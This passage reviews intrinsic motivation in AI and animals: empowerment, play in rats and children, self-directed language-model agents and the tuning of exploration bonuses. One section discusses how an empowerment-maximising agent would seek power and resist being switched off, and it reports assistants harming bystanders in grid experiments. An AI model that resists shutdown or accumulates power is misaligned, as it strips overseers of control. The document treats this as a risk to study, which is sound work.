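The measure comes from the theory of communication. An engineer can ask how much information a noisy telephone line could carry if the sender used it as well as possible. Klyubin and colleagues treat an agent's actions as the message sent and its later observations as the message received:

empowerment = max over p(a) of [H(S′) − H(S′ | A)]

Here A is an action or a sequence of actions, S′ is the observation that follows, and H is entropy, or average surprise. The first term measures how varied the observations are, and the second measures how unpredictable they remain once the action is known. Their difference is the mutual information between actions and observations. Empowerment is the maximum of this difference over all probability distributions p(a) on the actions, so it depends on what the agent could do rather than what it usually does.

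Suppose an agent on a grid can move in four directions or stay where it is, and always knows its position. In the open, one step can put it in any of five cells. Each action always has the same result, so the second term is zero and the agent's empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls and leave the agent where it was, so it can reach only three cells and its empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If it chose its five actions equally often, it would stay put three times in five, and its actions would share only 1.37 bits of information with its next position. Empowerment is the maximum over all action probabilities, which the agent reaches here by making the three cells equally likely.

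The contrast grows as the agent looks further ahead. In two steps, it can reach 13 cells from the open but only 6 from a corner. In five steps, it can reach 61 cells from the open, which gives an empowerment of 5.93 bits.

Klyubin and colleagues then put a box on the grid. If the box can't move, it blocks some paths, and an agent near it can reach as few as 58 cells in five steps. If the agent can push the box, its empowerment near the box rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because it can now produce about 221 combinations of its own position and the box's. But if the agent can't see the box, pushing it adds no empowerment. In a companion paper, *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv note that a neurosurgeon might see you make a particular neuron fire, but you won't know that you control it if you never perceive the result.

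A screen of random images therefore adds little empowerment. If one of 50 photographs appears at random whatever the agent does, each brings 5.6 bits of surprise. Knowing the action doesn't make the photograph any easier to predict, so the two entropies are equal and empowerment is zero. A button that changes the photograph at random gives slightly more empowerment, because the agent can decide whether to change the picture. One press in 50 brings back the same picture, so the button gives about 0.93 bits. A remote control that selects any of the 50 photographs by number would give the full 5.6 bits. Empowerment thus largely avoids the noisy-TV problem without requiring an estimate of how noisy the screen is.

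### Estimating empowerment in larger worlds

Counting reachable cells works only in small worlds without randomness. With five actions, there are 3,125 possible sequences of five steps and almost 10 million of ten. If outcomes are partly random, the standard method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It starts with equal probabilities for all actions, raises the probability of those whose outcomes differ most from the average, and repeats until the result settles. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) describes this as too computationally demanding for a robot to do while moving.

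In a continuous world, a robot with perfect sensors could distinguish between any two positions, however close together, so its empowerment would be infinite. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) keeps empowerment finite by adding noise to the sensor. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) interprets the resulting empowerment as the volume of final states that the agent can reach.

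For large worlds, *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) and many earlier works estimate empowerment with a neural network that infers from a later state which actions led to it, much like the inverse model in Pathak and colleagues' curiosity module. If the agent picks among four actions equally often and the network always identifies the right one with certainty, the estimate is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If the outcomes all look alike, the network can do no better than chance and the estimate is zero. The estimate is a lower bound, and it can be far below the true value when the network predicts poorly or the agent hasn't yet learned to use its options.

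*Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026) estimates empowerment from recordings of past behaviour, before the agent acts. The system learns 50 skills and predicts where each would lead from a given state. The more distinct these futures are, the higher the state's empowerment. But in a world without randomness, two skills count as completely distinct if their paths never touch, even if they run a millimetre apart, and the estimate then hits its ceiling. The method therefore adds a little noise to the actions so that neighbouring paths overlap. Of four older methods adapted for comparison, one hit its ceiling almost everywhere in the test mazes and another produced virtually unbounded values.

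Garg and colleagues' own estimates of empowerment look sensible. They peak where corridors meet, drop in dead ends, and collapse at the entrances to teleporters that send the agent somewhere random. However, the true values are too hard to calculate in these environments, so the researchers could check the estimates only against their own expectations.

### Why an empowered agent may stop exploring

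Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) point out in *Empowerment* that their measure is not designed to make an agent explore. An agent that knows little about its world but already has many options has no reason to learn more. A junction in a maze keeps its full value no matter how often the agent returns. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar risk, that an agent may stay in a small area where it can switch between many states.

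This can go wrong if the agent wrongly believes that the box is fixed. It then estimates that it has fewer options near the box, so it keeps away and never finds out that it could push the box. A curious agent would eventually bump into the box and be surprised when it moved.

Even in a familiar world, the most empowered state may not be a useful one. Garg and colleagues found that a robot arm's empowerment rises as it grasps a block and falls when it lifts the block, because the gripper then has to stay closed. An arm rewarded only for empowerment might hover beside the block without ever lifting it.

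To avoid this, Garg and colleagues give every action a bonus based on the highest empowerment reached at any point on the same journey, rather than rewarding each moment spent in an empowered state. The agent can then leave a junction without losing the bonus for reaching it. They also reduce the bonus to zero halfway through training. The method sped up learning in several tasks with rare rewards and made little difference in the others. Salge and colleagues see empowerment as a complement to curiosity, and the box example supports this view, since an agent needs an accurate world model before it can tell where its options are.

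### Whether control is rewarding in itself

Salge and colleagues suggest that evolution produced organisms that behave as if they were maximising empowerment when they have no specific goal. As an example, they note that most people would prefer to own a corkscrew even when they have no bottle to open. Being prepared would help an animal survive in many situations for which its genes could not encode a response in advance. Death would also be the worst outcome for such an animal, because its actions would no longer make any difference and its empowerment would be zero. Rolls lists control over actions as a reward without giving an adaptive reason, which this hypothesis would supply. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that work on empowerment has not yet established the hypothesis.

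Control usually brings food, safety or money, so an animal that seeks control may want only those. To test whether it also values control itself, an experimenter has to offer a choice that brings no more reward than having no choice. In 1980 Charles Catania and Terje Sagvolden let pigeons choose, by pecking, between a situation where several keys could produce food and one where only a single key could. Food came on the same schedule in both, and the pigeons tended to prefer having several keys.

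Lauren Leotti and Mauricio Delgado reported a similar preference in people in *The Inherent Reward of Choice* (2011). A cue told participants whether they could choose between two keys or would have to press the one the computer picked. They won as much on average either way, yet they liked the choice cue more, and it produced more activity in the ventral striatum.

These experiments show that choice can be attractive even when it brings no extra reward. The attraction may still be learned, since having more options usually does lead to more reward outside the laboratory. The human result also doesn't fit the formula very well. Participants' choices gave them no real influence over how much they won, so their empowerment over the money was close to zero with or without a choice. They may value the act of choosing, or the feeling of control, more than control itself.

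*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) links empowerment to Martin Seligman's idea, from research on helplessness, that people learn to avoid situations in which their actions have random effects or none, and that being forced into such situations can harm their mental health. This suggests that losing control is unpleasant, although in daily life people who lose control often lose other things too.

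### Players who build what leads to more

*Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) looks for evidence that empowerment influenced the choices of 29,493 people playing *Little Alchemy 2*. Players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine two elements at a time to make new ones, such as lava from fire and earth. The game has 720 elements, but only about one in 75 of the possible combinations produces anything. The players were unpaid and tried 158 combinations on average.

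The researchers defined an element's empowerment as the number of other elements it can help make. "Human" can help make 83 and "alien" one. This is simpler than the information-theoretic measure, though in a world without randomness both depend on counting possible outcomes. Players couldn't know these numbers, so the researchers approximated the players' intuitions with neural networks trained on word meanings and parts of the game's rules.

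They then compared models that predicted which combinations players would choose. An uncertainty model favoured elements that a player had rarely used, and an empowerment model favoured combinations likely to produce elements with many further uses. A mixture of the two fitted best, with a weight of 0.38 for empowerment and 0.22 for uncertainty. A habit of reusing recent elements had a much larger weight (1.76), partly because unsuccessful elements stayed on the screen, but accounting for this habit did not remove the effect of empowerment. Players were also more likely to continue after making an empowering element. Success in itself made them less likely to continue, perhaps because people like to stop on a success.

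To check whether players were simply picking combinations they expected to work, Brändle and colleagues paired each chosen combination with an alternative that had the same result, so that both worked or both failed. Empowerment still predicted the choices, but weakly, with a weight of 0.08.

In a follow-up, 97 people played a smaller version of the game, and 98 played a version with scrambled pictures and meaningless names. Empowerment had a weight of 0.30 for the first group and no positive effect for the second. Players therefore needed their knowledge of the world to recognise promising elements, though those with the scrambled version may still have been interested in finding them.

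The study is good evidence that people plan for future possibilities when they explore, but weaker evidence that they value possibilities for their own sake. Someone who only wanted to see as many new elements as possible would also make "human" early, because it leads to 83 more. A stricter test would offer players elements that open up many combinations they have already seen.

### Keeping options open and acquiring power

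Klyubin and colleagues drew their idea partly from the way animals seek dominance and people and states seek money and power. For anyone unsure what to do, they recommend "actions leading to higher status, more power, money and control". This rule is worrying in an artificial agent. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) reviews work by Alexander Turner and others suggesting that most reward functions already favour keeping future choices open. But an agent with another goal wants options as a means and will give them up to reach that goal, while an agent rewarded for empowerment has no further goal to give them up for. It would also have a reason to prevent people from switching it off, since that would leave it with no options.

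The logarithm in the formula weakens this drive but doesn't end it, because each doubling of the agent's options adds one bit, whether from one to two or from 1,000 to 2,000. How far the agent looks ahead matters more. An agent that looks five steps ahead on a grid has little to gain from slowly accumulating power, but the danger grows as designers extend the horizon and the range of things the agent can affect.

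### Rewarding a helper for someone else's options

A contrary proposal is to reward an artificial helper for the empowerment of the person it serves, so that it doesn't need to work out what the person wants. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies this to coding assistants. The assistant learns to fill in predictable text and leave the important design decisions to the programmer.

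A helper rewarded for a person's empowerment could still get in their way. If they want to sit in the corner of the grid, where they have fewer options, the helper has a reason to keep them out. It may also harm other people. Yang and colleagues tested for such harm on five-by-five grids containing a user, a bystander, movable boxes and an assistant. They trained some assistants to maximise the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table gives the share of 100 random layouts in which the bystander ended up with less empowerment than when the assistant acted at random.

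| What the assistant could do | Rewarded for user's empowerment (%) | Rewarded for helping with inferred goal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43 | 49 |
| Push or pull neighbouring boxes | 56 | 61 |
| Move any box | 31 | 58 |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27 | 96 |

In the first two rows, the difference between the objectives could easily be due to chance. In the last two, the assistants rewarded for empowerment did far less harm. Yang and colleagues suggest that goal-inferring assistants froze the bystander because its movements interfered with the user's route, whereas the calculation of the user's empowerment already accounted for a bystander moving at random. But even the assistants rewarded for empowerment did some harm, though they weren't rewarded for it. One that could only push boxes moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there.

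The original assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in 106 layouts. When the bystander's empowerment was added to the reward, the assistant increased it in 52 per cent of those layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals as a result, and someone still has to decide how much each person's options should count.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) addresses that decision with rules for combining the power of many people. It also replaces the information-theoretic measure with one based on how wide a range of possible goals each person can attain.

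## Play as a goal of its own

A reward for keeping options open can't easily explain games, because most rules take options away. A child who decides to cross a room without touching the floor can reach fewer places than one who walks. Rolls lists play as a reward separate from novelty and control over actions, but gives no adaptive reason for it. Play needs to be listed as a separate reward only if animals want to play without having learned to, and if a reward for novelty, learning or control would not already make them play.

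### What counts as play

Researchers usually recognise play by five criteria from the ethologist Gordon Burghardt. According to *Playing it cool*, a study of young Tibetan macaques, playful behaviour

1. has little immediate function;
2. is voluntary and rewarding in itself;
3. differs from the serious version of the same behaviour, for example by being exaggerated or incomplete;
4. recurs, but not in a rigid form;
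5. happens when the animal is free of stress and outside pressure, in a "relaxed field".

Two well-fed puppies that wrestle without biting hard meet all five criteria, while a caged bear that paces the same path all day fails the fourth. The criteria do not specify what play is for, unlike an older definition by Robert Fagen, which defined play partly as the practice of skills and relationships.

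The psychologist Corinne Hutt distinguished exploration, in which a child finds out what a new toy does, from play, in which she finds out what she can do with it. *Learning in embodied action-perception loops through exploration* (2011) recounts that children often inspect an object before they play with it. Hutt suggested that curiosity drives the inspection and boredom drives the play, which keeps the stimulation changing. For example, a child who already knows that a lever rings a bell may still try ringing it with her elbow.

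### Rats that play without having learned to

Most experiments on play use young rats, which chase and wrestle until one pins the other on its back. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and his colleagues counted these pins. In *The psychobiology of play*, Panksepp, Siviy and Normansell explain that researchers can tightly control rats' play in experiments by keeping the rats alone beforehand.

Rats will learn a route to reach a playmate. Normansell and Panksepp (1990), in *Effects of morphine and naloxone on play‐rewarded spatial discrimination in juvenile rats*, trained them in a T-shaped maze where the reward was a chance to play. Neither morphine nor naloxone, a drug that blocks morphine's effects, changed which way the rats turned or how fast they ran while learning. Yet morphine does make rats start more play and keep it up for longer, according to *Nuancing ‘Emotional’ Social Play*. That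 paper also reviews place-preference experiments, in which a rat plays in one compartment and spends time without play in another, and researchers later see which one it prefers. Chimpanzees chose play half the time when the alternative was a favourite food, and 80 per cent of the time when it was ordinary chow.

An animal might seek a playmate for company, or because it has learned to like play. Ikemoto and Panksepp tested the second possibility in *The effects of early social isolation on the motivation for social play*. They housed 15-day-old rats, which had hardly begun to play, with their mother and other pups, with other pups only, or alone. From day 24 every rat lived alone. When the researchers paired rats with the same upbringing, those isolated from day 15 play-fought no less often than the others. These rats had spent their first two weeks with their families, so they might have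 learned to like contact, but they had little chance to learn that play leads to anything else. A similar rearing experiment would help settle whether novelty is an unlearned reward.

Isolation also makes rats keener to play afterwards, which Ikemoto and Panksepp took as a sign that the brain regulates play somewhat as it regulates eating. Researchers still use this rebound. In *The nucleus accumbens to ventral pallidum pathway regulates social play behavior*, each rat spent 24 hours alone before being filmed with a partner for ten minutes. The rebound may not last. In *Neurexin1α knockout in rats causes aberrant social behaviour*, rats that had spent three weeks alone and then four days in company pounced on and pinned each other about as often as rats that had never been isolated. Play therefore fits Hull's idea of a drive better than curiosity does, although a rat that hasn't played has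 no obvious bodily deficit.

In *Effects of neonatal decortication on the social play of juvenile rats*, Panksepp, Normansell and colleagues removed the cortex, the brain's outer layer, from newborn rats. Pairs of these rats pinned each other about half as often as intact rats, and more briefly. Their play otherwise looked essentially normal, and it was just as vigorous when measured by a platform that registered movement. Small injuries deep in the brain can do more harm. In *Dorsomedial diencephalic involvement in the juvenile play of rats*, a study of 54 rats, Siviy and Panksepp found that damage to one part of the thalamus, a relay station beneath the cortex, reduced pinning by 33 per cent, and damage to another part reduced it by 73 per cent.

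These results fit the view in *Toward a Neuroscientific Understanding of Play* that deeper circuits motivate a rat to play and the cortex refines how it plays. The rats raised alone are better evidence that the motivation is unlearned. Together, the experiments make a stronger case that genes specify rough-and-tumble play as a goal in rats than anyone has made for novelty.

Genes affect how much rats play. In the neurexin study, rats that lacked the gene for this protein pounced and pinned more than normal rats did. But they also explored other rats less, so the gene does not affect only play.

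### What play might be for

*The drivers and functions of rock juggling in otters* points out that play uses energy and risks injury. Natural selection should therefore remove it unless it brings some benefit. The oldest suggested benefit is that young animals practise skills they will need as adults, but the evidence for this is poor. Tim Caro found that kittens raised without toys grew up to hunt as well as kittens raised with them, and Lynda Sharpe found that meerkats that played more did not become better hunters.

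The idea that play is practice for dealing with other animals has more support. In *Social play experience in juvenile rats is indispensable for appropriate socio-sexual behavior*, researchers kept young rats from playing by isolating them or by using a barrier that allowed some social contact. Males that had missed as little as two weeks of play mounted females less often as adults, even if they had had social contact through the barrier. They also differed from males that had played in sociability and aggression. Females were hyperactive for a while and did worse on a test of empathy while deprived of play, but the researchers found no other effects in them. Females therefore seemed to need play much less than males, which would be odd if play were essential practice for social life in general.

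Marek Špinka and his colleagues proposed that play trains animals for the unexpected. An animal that deliberately loses its balance or lets a weaker partner get on top learns to recover, which should help when it slips while fleeing. This explains why animals make play harder for themselves, as when crows and monkeys balance on unstable branches. However, animals that handicap themselves in play may not cope any better with real emergencies. Testing this would require comparing them with animals that hadn't played this way.

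The idea that play strengthens social bonds has the least support. Time spent playing when young has not predicted less aggression or closer groups in wallabies, rats, meerkats or monkeys. Some play may have no function. Dolphins blow bubbles to trap fish, and *Not Playing by the Rules* (Chu and Schulz, 2023) mentions the suggestion that they also do it when no fish are around simply because a useful habit has carried over into other situations.

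### Children who take the long way round

Chu and Schulz studied how children make simple things needlessly difficult when they play, which none of these theories fully explains. They first showed 24 children three stories in which one character did a job efficiently and another inefficiently, for instance by hopping in circles towards a box. When asked who was playing, 14 children picked the inefficient character in all three stories, and nine more did in two.

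In the next experiment, 38 four- and five-year-olds had to fetch things themselves. One room had a box of stickers in plain view at the centre of a spiral path marked on the carpet. The other had pencils in a cup on a low desk and more pencils hanging on the wall, some so high that a child had to jump to reach them. Each child visited both rooms. In one, the experimenter asked for help getting the object, and in the other she suggested playing a game to get it.

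| Children who made the task needlessly hard | When asked to help | When asked to play |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers | 0 of 19 | 12 of 19 |
| Pencils | 7 of 19 | 13 of 19 |
| Both tasks | 7 of 38 | 25 of 38 |

The difference was clear for the stickers and for both tasks together, but could have been due to chance for the pencils alone. The children were not behaving randomly, since all 13 who went for a pencil on the wall during play reached straight up for it, and 11 of the 12 who didn't run directly to the stickers kept to the spiral. Chu and Schulz call this conditional rationality, meaning that a child chooses an odd goal or rule and then pursues it efficiently. Some children went further than the researchers had planned. Six walked round the spiral twice, one walked it backwards, and one went round five times, at one point putting the stickers back to do another lap.

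This is a problem for theories in which children explore to gain information. The stickers were in full view, so the children learned nothing about where the stickers were by walking the spiral. Learning about their own balance is a weak explanation too, because four-year-olds already know how to walk along a line and would learn very little from a fifth lap.

In a third experiment, children searched for a ball that was equally likely to be in a single drawer or somewhere among twelve others. Opening the single drawer provides 1 bit of information on average, while opening one of the twelve provides 0.25 bits, because it has a 1 in 24 chance of containing the ball. In a similar task, children looked for a musical button hidden on toys with two or eight buttons. Each child did one task because they needed the ball or the music for another toy, and then did the other as a game of hide-and-seek.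 Across the original experiment and a replication, 61 of 80 four- and five-year-olds began with the smaller set when they needed what they were looking for, while 54 of 80 chose the larger set for the game.

Chu and Schulz count this choice as another case of needless effort, but an information seeker might make it too. The experimenter asked which set the child wanted to play with. If children took this to mean that the ball would be in whichever set they picked, they would learn nothing from finding it in the single drawer, but would gain log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits, from finding it among twelve. The walk round the spiral is therefore stronger evidence against information gain than this choice is.

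Their explanation is that people find it rewarding to invent goals and to change the usual costs and rewards. A made-up problem gives a child something definite to plan for, which leads her to ideas she would not otherwise have had. If children explored only where they expected to learn something, they would miss whatever they had no reason to expect. In *Explore, Exploit, Create*, Diggs-Galligan, Chu and colleagues similarly argue that the value of information can't explain the variety of children's play.

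The experiments show that children make tasks harder than necessary when they play, but didn't measure whether this gave the children new ideas. Chu and Schulz acknowledge that the children may have been acting on what they thought the word "game" meant.

### Whether a single reward could produce play

Novelty explains why a child varies a game but not why she walks the same spiral five times. Learning progress explains why she practises a cartwheel, but it would stop rewarding her once she had mastered it. In a simulation, Singh and colleagues found a reward for opening boxes that made an agent handle objects for no immediate benefit. However, the agent had no reason to vary how it opened the boxes.

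*Learning in embodied action-perception loops through exploration* suggests that two intrinsic rewards may correspond to Hutt's two stages. Information gain would produce the inspection, and a quantity called predictive information would produce the play. Predictive information measures how much an agent's present observation tells it about the next one:

I = H(S′) − H(S′ | S)

As in the formula for empowerment, H is average surprise, S is the present observation and S′ is the next one. The reward is high when experience is varied but predictable, so it doesn't disappear once the agent has learned how things work. But an agent that walked round the same eight squares in the same order forever would earn a reward of log₂ 8, or 3 bits, the maximum for eight squares. Its behaviour, like the bear's pacing, would fail Burghardt's fourth criterion.

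Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, lets the agent choose its own reward function. The agent picks a goal state, receives 1 for reaching it and 0 otherwise, and prefers goals that should turn out better than it expects:

U = V − V̂

V is the return the agent would actually get by pursuing the goal, and V̂ is its current estimate of that return. Suppose a child is certain, correctly, that she can take a pencil from the cup. Ignoring the discount for delay, U is 1 − 1 = 0. If she thinks she has a 50 per cent chance of reaching a pencil on the wall but would actually succeed 80 per cent of the time, U is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so she jumps for that pencil. Once she can reach it reliably and knows she can, U falls to zero and she looks for another goal.

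This explains a preference for challenges better than a reward for information does. But a child who could foresee the pleasant surprise would have reason to raise her estimate immediately, which would remove the surprise, so Gershman has to assume that the estimate stays fixed or changes slowly. The spiral is also hard to explain with this formula, because a child who has just walked it should not expect walking it again to surprise her.

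All these formulas also score activities or goals without inventing them. Rough-and-tumble play in rats may not need much invention, because genes could make particular kinds of contact with another young rat rewarding. But a child who pretends the carpet is lava has to invent the goal of staying off it before a formula can score that goal.

### Agents that choose their own goals

Researchers call an artificial agent autotelic if it sets its own goals and learns to reach them. Such an agent needs ways to represent goals, choose among them and tell whether it has succeeded. The learning-progress robots in Paris chose among regions of experience. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model agent that acts in a text-based world and whose goals are written instructions. A success function returns 1 if the agent has carried out the instruction and 0 otherwise.

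The agent chooses goals by learning progress, which is hard to measure when there are very many of them. Testing every goal again and again takes too long, and grouping similar goals by hand requires an expert. Gaven and colleagues train a second version of the language model to estimate the agent's chance of success at each goal from its recent results. Because the model represents goals with similar meanings in similar ways, a success at one goal also changes its estimates for related ones. The program compares the estimate with an older one:

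ALP = |present chance of success − earlier chance of success|

ALP stands for absolute learning progress. It measures how much the agent's chance of success at a goal has changed, whether up or down, so that the agent also returns to goals it is forgetting. Suppose its chance of success has risen from 0.2 to 0.5 at one goal and from 0.9 to 1 at another, and has stayed at 0 at a third, which is impossible. The scores are 0.3, 0.1 and 0. When the agent isn't choosing at random, it therefore picks the first goal three times as often as the second and never picks the third. All of its choices are random at the start of training, and this share falls to one in five.

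This was the only method tested that let the agent master every goal without experts grouping the goals. Gaven and colleagues cite Ten and colleagues' monster game as evidence that people choose goals in this way, although the average player in that game gave progress almost no weight. Their agent also selects from goals its designers supplied, whereas a child at play can make up a new game.

### Language models with nothing to do

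Language models are trained on text about so many human activities that designers have started using them to suggest goals. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the models choose goals as people do. It compared five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 175 people in a potion-brewing game. On each of 144 turns, the player picked one of six potions and guessed its recipe, and some recipes gave clues to others. The people were not paid extra to learn the recipes or told that a test would follow.

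People explored the potions gradually, and different people pursued different ones. Most models either found one recipe and kept brewing it or did surprisingly badly, and separate runs of the same model were similar. Asking models to reason step by step or to imagine being a student in the experiment helped only a little. Molinaro and colleagues got the same overall result when they connected a newer model, GPT-5.4, to the version of the game made for people.

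In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put thirteen Claude Opus 4.7 agents on separate simulated islands for 30 hours each. Each island had hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agents received text descriptions of their surroundings and could move, jump, and pick up, place or throw objects. They had no task or reward. Every hour, the program reset each island and its agent's working context, but the agent kept its written notes.

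The agents built towers, drew pictures with cubes, and used the ring as a basketball hoop. One surrounded a monument with eight cubes and tried to hop all the way round without touching the ground. Another found that none of the 50 catches in its juggling record were real, so it cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. They also learned useful things. When the researchers later asked agents to put as many objects as possible on the island's highest point, the experienced ones managed 10.3 on average, compared with 3.5 for agents new to the island. Deleting one agent's notes on how to make extra cubes reduced the number of towers it could build from six to two.

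Cloos and colleagues identify four signs of play in this behaviour: invented rules, repetition with variation, make-believe, and goals that serve no further purpose. They argue that the agents can't just have been replaying their training data, because they learned things about a new world. But this learning doesn't show that the agents valued the activity for itself. The researchers gave each agent a file describing it as "naturally curious" and easily bored, and separately instructed it to do whatever it wanted. Five more agents didn't get the curiosity file, but they too had learned from human writing what someone alone on an island might do. The researchers also had a language model rate the agents' playfulness from their transcripts, so an agent could score well partly by describing its actions vividly.

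These agents come closer to human play than Gaven and colleagues' agent does, because they made up their own goals and rules. However, they had no intrinsic reward in the sense used for curious programs, since nothing calculated a reward from their experience or used one to train them. It's also unclear how voluntary their activity was, because the program prompted an agent to continue whenever it stopped. Some agents that seemed to be resting answered with a single full stop.

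Both kinds of agent lack the social side of animal play. Young animals have to let each other know that an attack isn't serious. *Adult–adult play in captive lowland gorillas (Gorilla gorilla gorilla)* reports that gorillas made play faces mainly just before or after a playful attack, which lets the partner know what to expect. The island agents had no one to signal to, although the software allows several agents to share a world and talk.

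The relaxed field is harder to reproduce. An animal plays when it is fed and safe and stops when it gets hungry or sees a predator, so its play is a sign of its condition. The agents on the island could not go hungry or come to harm, and they had no work to return to. To meet this criterion more than trivially, an agent would need to have other needs and play only when they were met.

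## When exploration conflicts with other goals

An animal's brain must have some way of weighing play and curiosity against food and safety. Most reinforcement learning agents with intrinsic rewards use only one number for this, the weight β on the exploration bonus.

### Choosing the weight

Suppose an agent adds a novelty reward, multiplied by a weight β, to the points it earns in a game. It has found a spot where it earns 0.1 points per step. An unexplored room would give it a novelty reward of 1 per step for 20 steps, and a source of noise would give it 0.25 per step forever. Ignoring travel and discounting, the agent leaves its spot for the room only if β is above 0.1, and for the noise only if β is above 0.4. Any weight between 0.1 and 0.4 therefore makes it explore the room and ignore the noise. In a second game with points ten times as large, the weight has to lie between 1 and 4,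 so no single weight suits both games. If the noise gave a larger novelty reward per step than the room, no weight would work even in the first game.

Garg and colleagues tried weights of 3, 10 and 30 for their empowerment bonus. When a robot arm had to move a cube, a weight of 10 worked best and 3 was barely better than no bonus. In a maze for a four-legged robot, all three weights helped.

Unlike a shaping reward, an exploration bonus can change which policy is best. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) notes that E3B and NovelD, which reward what is new within the current attempt and reset for the next, can do this. A bonus that fades permanently does less lasting harm, but *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that some bonuses may not fade in a noisy world, and a persistent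 bonus can leave the agent with the wrong policy.

Designers can also reduce β during training, but they have to decide when. *ICPO* (2025) compared four schedules for a bonus used in training a language model. The best one started low, rose and then declined. Schedules that began at full strength pushed the model in unhelpful directions early on and lowered its performance. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for adjusting the weight automatically, since the right balance may differ between tasks, stages of training and states.

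### Bonuses tuned on one game

For several years researchers usually chose β by trying values on *Montezuma's Revenge*. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) tested whether bonuses tuned this way helped in other games. They paired every bonus with the same learner, Rainbow, and trained it for 200 million frames, because earlier comparisons had mixed different learning algorithms and amounts of training. Their baseline was ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent usually takes the action that looks best but occasionally picks one at random.

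On *Montezuma's Revenge*, random network distillation and two kinds of pseudo-count each averaged close to 5,000 points, far more than the baseline. The advantage disappeared in six other games classed as hard to explore, and in *Gravitar* the baseline was clearly better. Across 60 Atari games, the exploration bonuses lowered performance about as much as they raised it. Methods that did best on *Montezuma's Revenge* often did worse than random exploration in easy games.

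The choice of tuning game was only part of the problem. Ali Taïga and colleagues retuned two of the bonuses on five easier games, but both still helped little outside a few games. Training for a billion frames didn't help in the hard games either. They concluded that better learning algorithms might explain much of the apparent progress in exploration.

These results apply to the exploration bonuses available at the time, combined with one learning algorithm and a fixed weight on the bonus. Agent57 instead learned a family of policies with different weights on curiosity and chose among them during training.

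### Attraction to danger

Burda and colleagues trained agents with random network distillation, which rewards unfamiliar screens. Once an agent had collected all the points it could reliably get in *Montezuma's Revenge*, it often kept returning to things that could kill it. It jumped back and forth over a rolling skull, moved between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda's team called this "dancing with skulls" and saw similar behaviour in *Pitfall!*.

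Their tentative explanation is that dangerous situations are hard to reach and tend to be brief, so they are rare in the agent's experience and stay novel. A safe corridor becomes familiar because the agent can stay there as long as it likes. If so, novelty is systematically biased towards danger. Dying would send the agents back to familiar screens, so they had a reason to survive the skull but no reason to avoid it.

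### Losing the way back

A bonus can also fail because it fades, a problem called detachment. *Go-Explore* (2019) describes an agent that starts each attempt between two mazes. It explores part of the west maze, using up the novelty along the way, then wanders into the east maze and explores all of it. The rest of the west maze would still be rewarding, but the path to it no longer is. If the agent has since forgotten the route, it has to find it again without the reward that led it there the first time.

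An agent can fail to get back to a state it has reached before, even if it remembers the route. Exploring agents often add random actions to whatever they do, and on a long or dangerous route a single wrong step may be fatal. *First return, then explore* (2020) calls this derailment. Both papers address it by having the agent return to a stored state first and explore only after arriving.

To avoid detachment, the agent needs a memory of where it had been making discoveries. A larger β would not help, because a bonus of zero remains zero when multiplied by β.

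### Letting the task limit the bonus

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, replaced the fixed weight with a condition. Their agent may pursue novelty as long as it earns as many points as it would have by pursuing points alone. Nobody knows in advance how many points that is, so their method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), trains two policies side by side. One seeks only points. The other seeks

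(1 + α) · r_extrinsic + r_intrinsic

where α (alpha) is never negative. From time to time, the program estimates how well each policy scores and updates α:

α ← α − step size × (score of mixed policy − score of points-only policy)

Suppose the mixed policy scores 80, the points-only policy scores 100 and the step size is 0.01. α then rises by 0.2, which makes points count for more. If the mixed policy is ahead, α falls. Only the relative weight of the two rewards matters, so this is like using a β of 1/(1 + α), which is 1 when α is 0 and 0.1 when α is 9. While neither policy has found any points, the condition doesn't limit exploration.

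Chen and colleagues tested EIPO on 61 Atari games with random network distillation as the bonus. An agent with a fixed bonus weight had a 49 per cent chance of beating one rewarded only for points. With EIPO, the chance was 65 per cent. In a smaller set of games, EIPO also did better than fixed weights tuned separately for each game, which suggests that changing the weight during training matters. α usually rose during training, but in *Carnival* it fell towards the end, and the agent's score jumped. A schedule that always reduces curiosity over time would have missed this gain.

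EIPO still needs some tuning. Its gains were less consistent with the intrinsic curiosity module, perhaps because α's starting value and step size suited only random network distillation. In games where the bonus already helped, EIPO's average score was slightly higher than the fixed weight's, but the difference was well within the margin of error.

*Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (2025) also sets a condition, but requires the agent to outperform a policy trained on the designer's hints, such as an exploration bonus, rather than one trained on the task alone. It also avoids EIPO's complicated rule for deciding which policy collects the data. Its guarantee is weaker, since an agent can beat a poor policy without being close to the best one.

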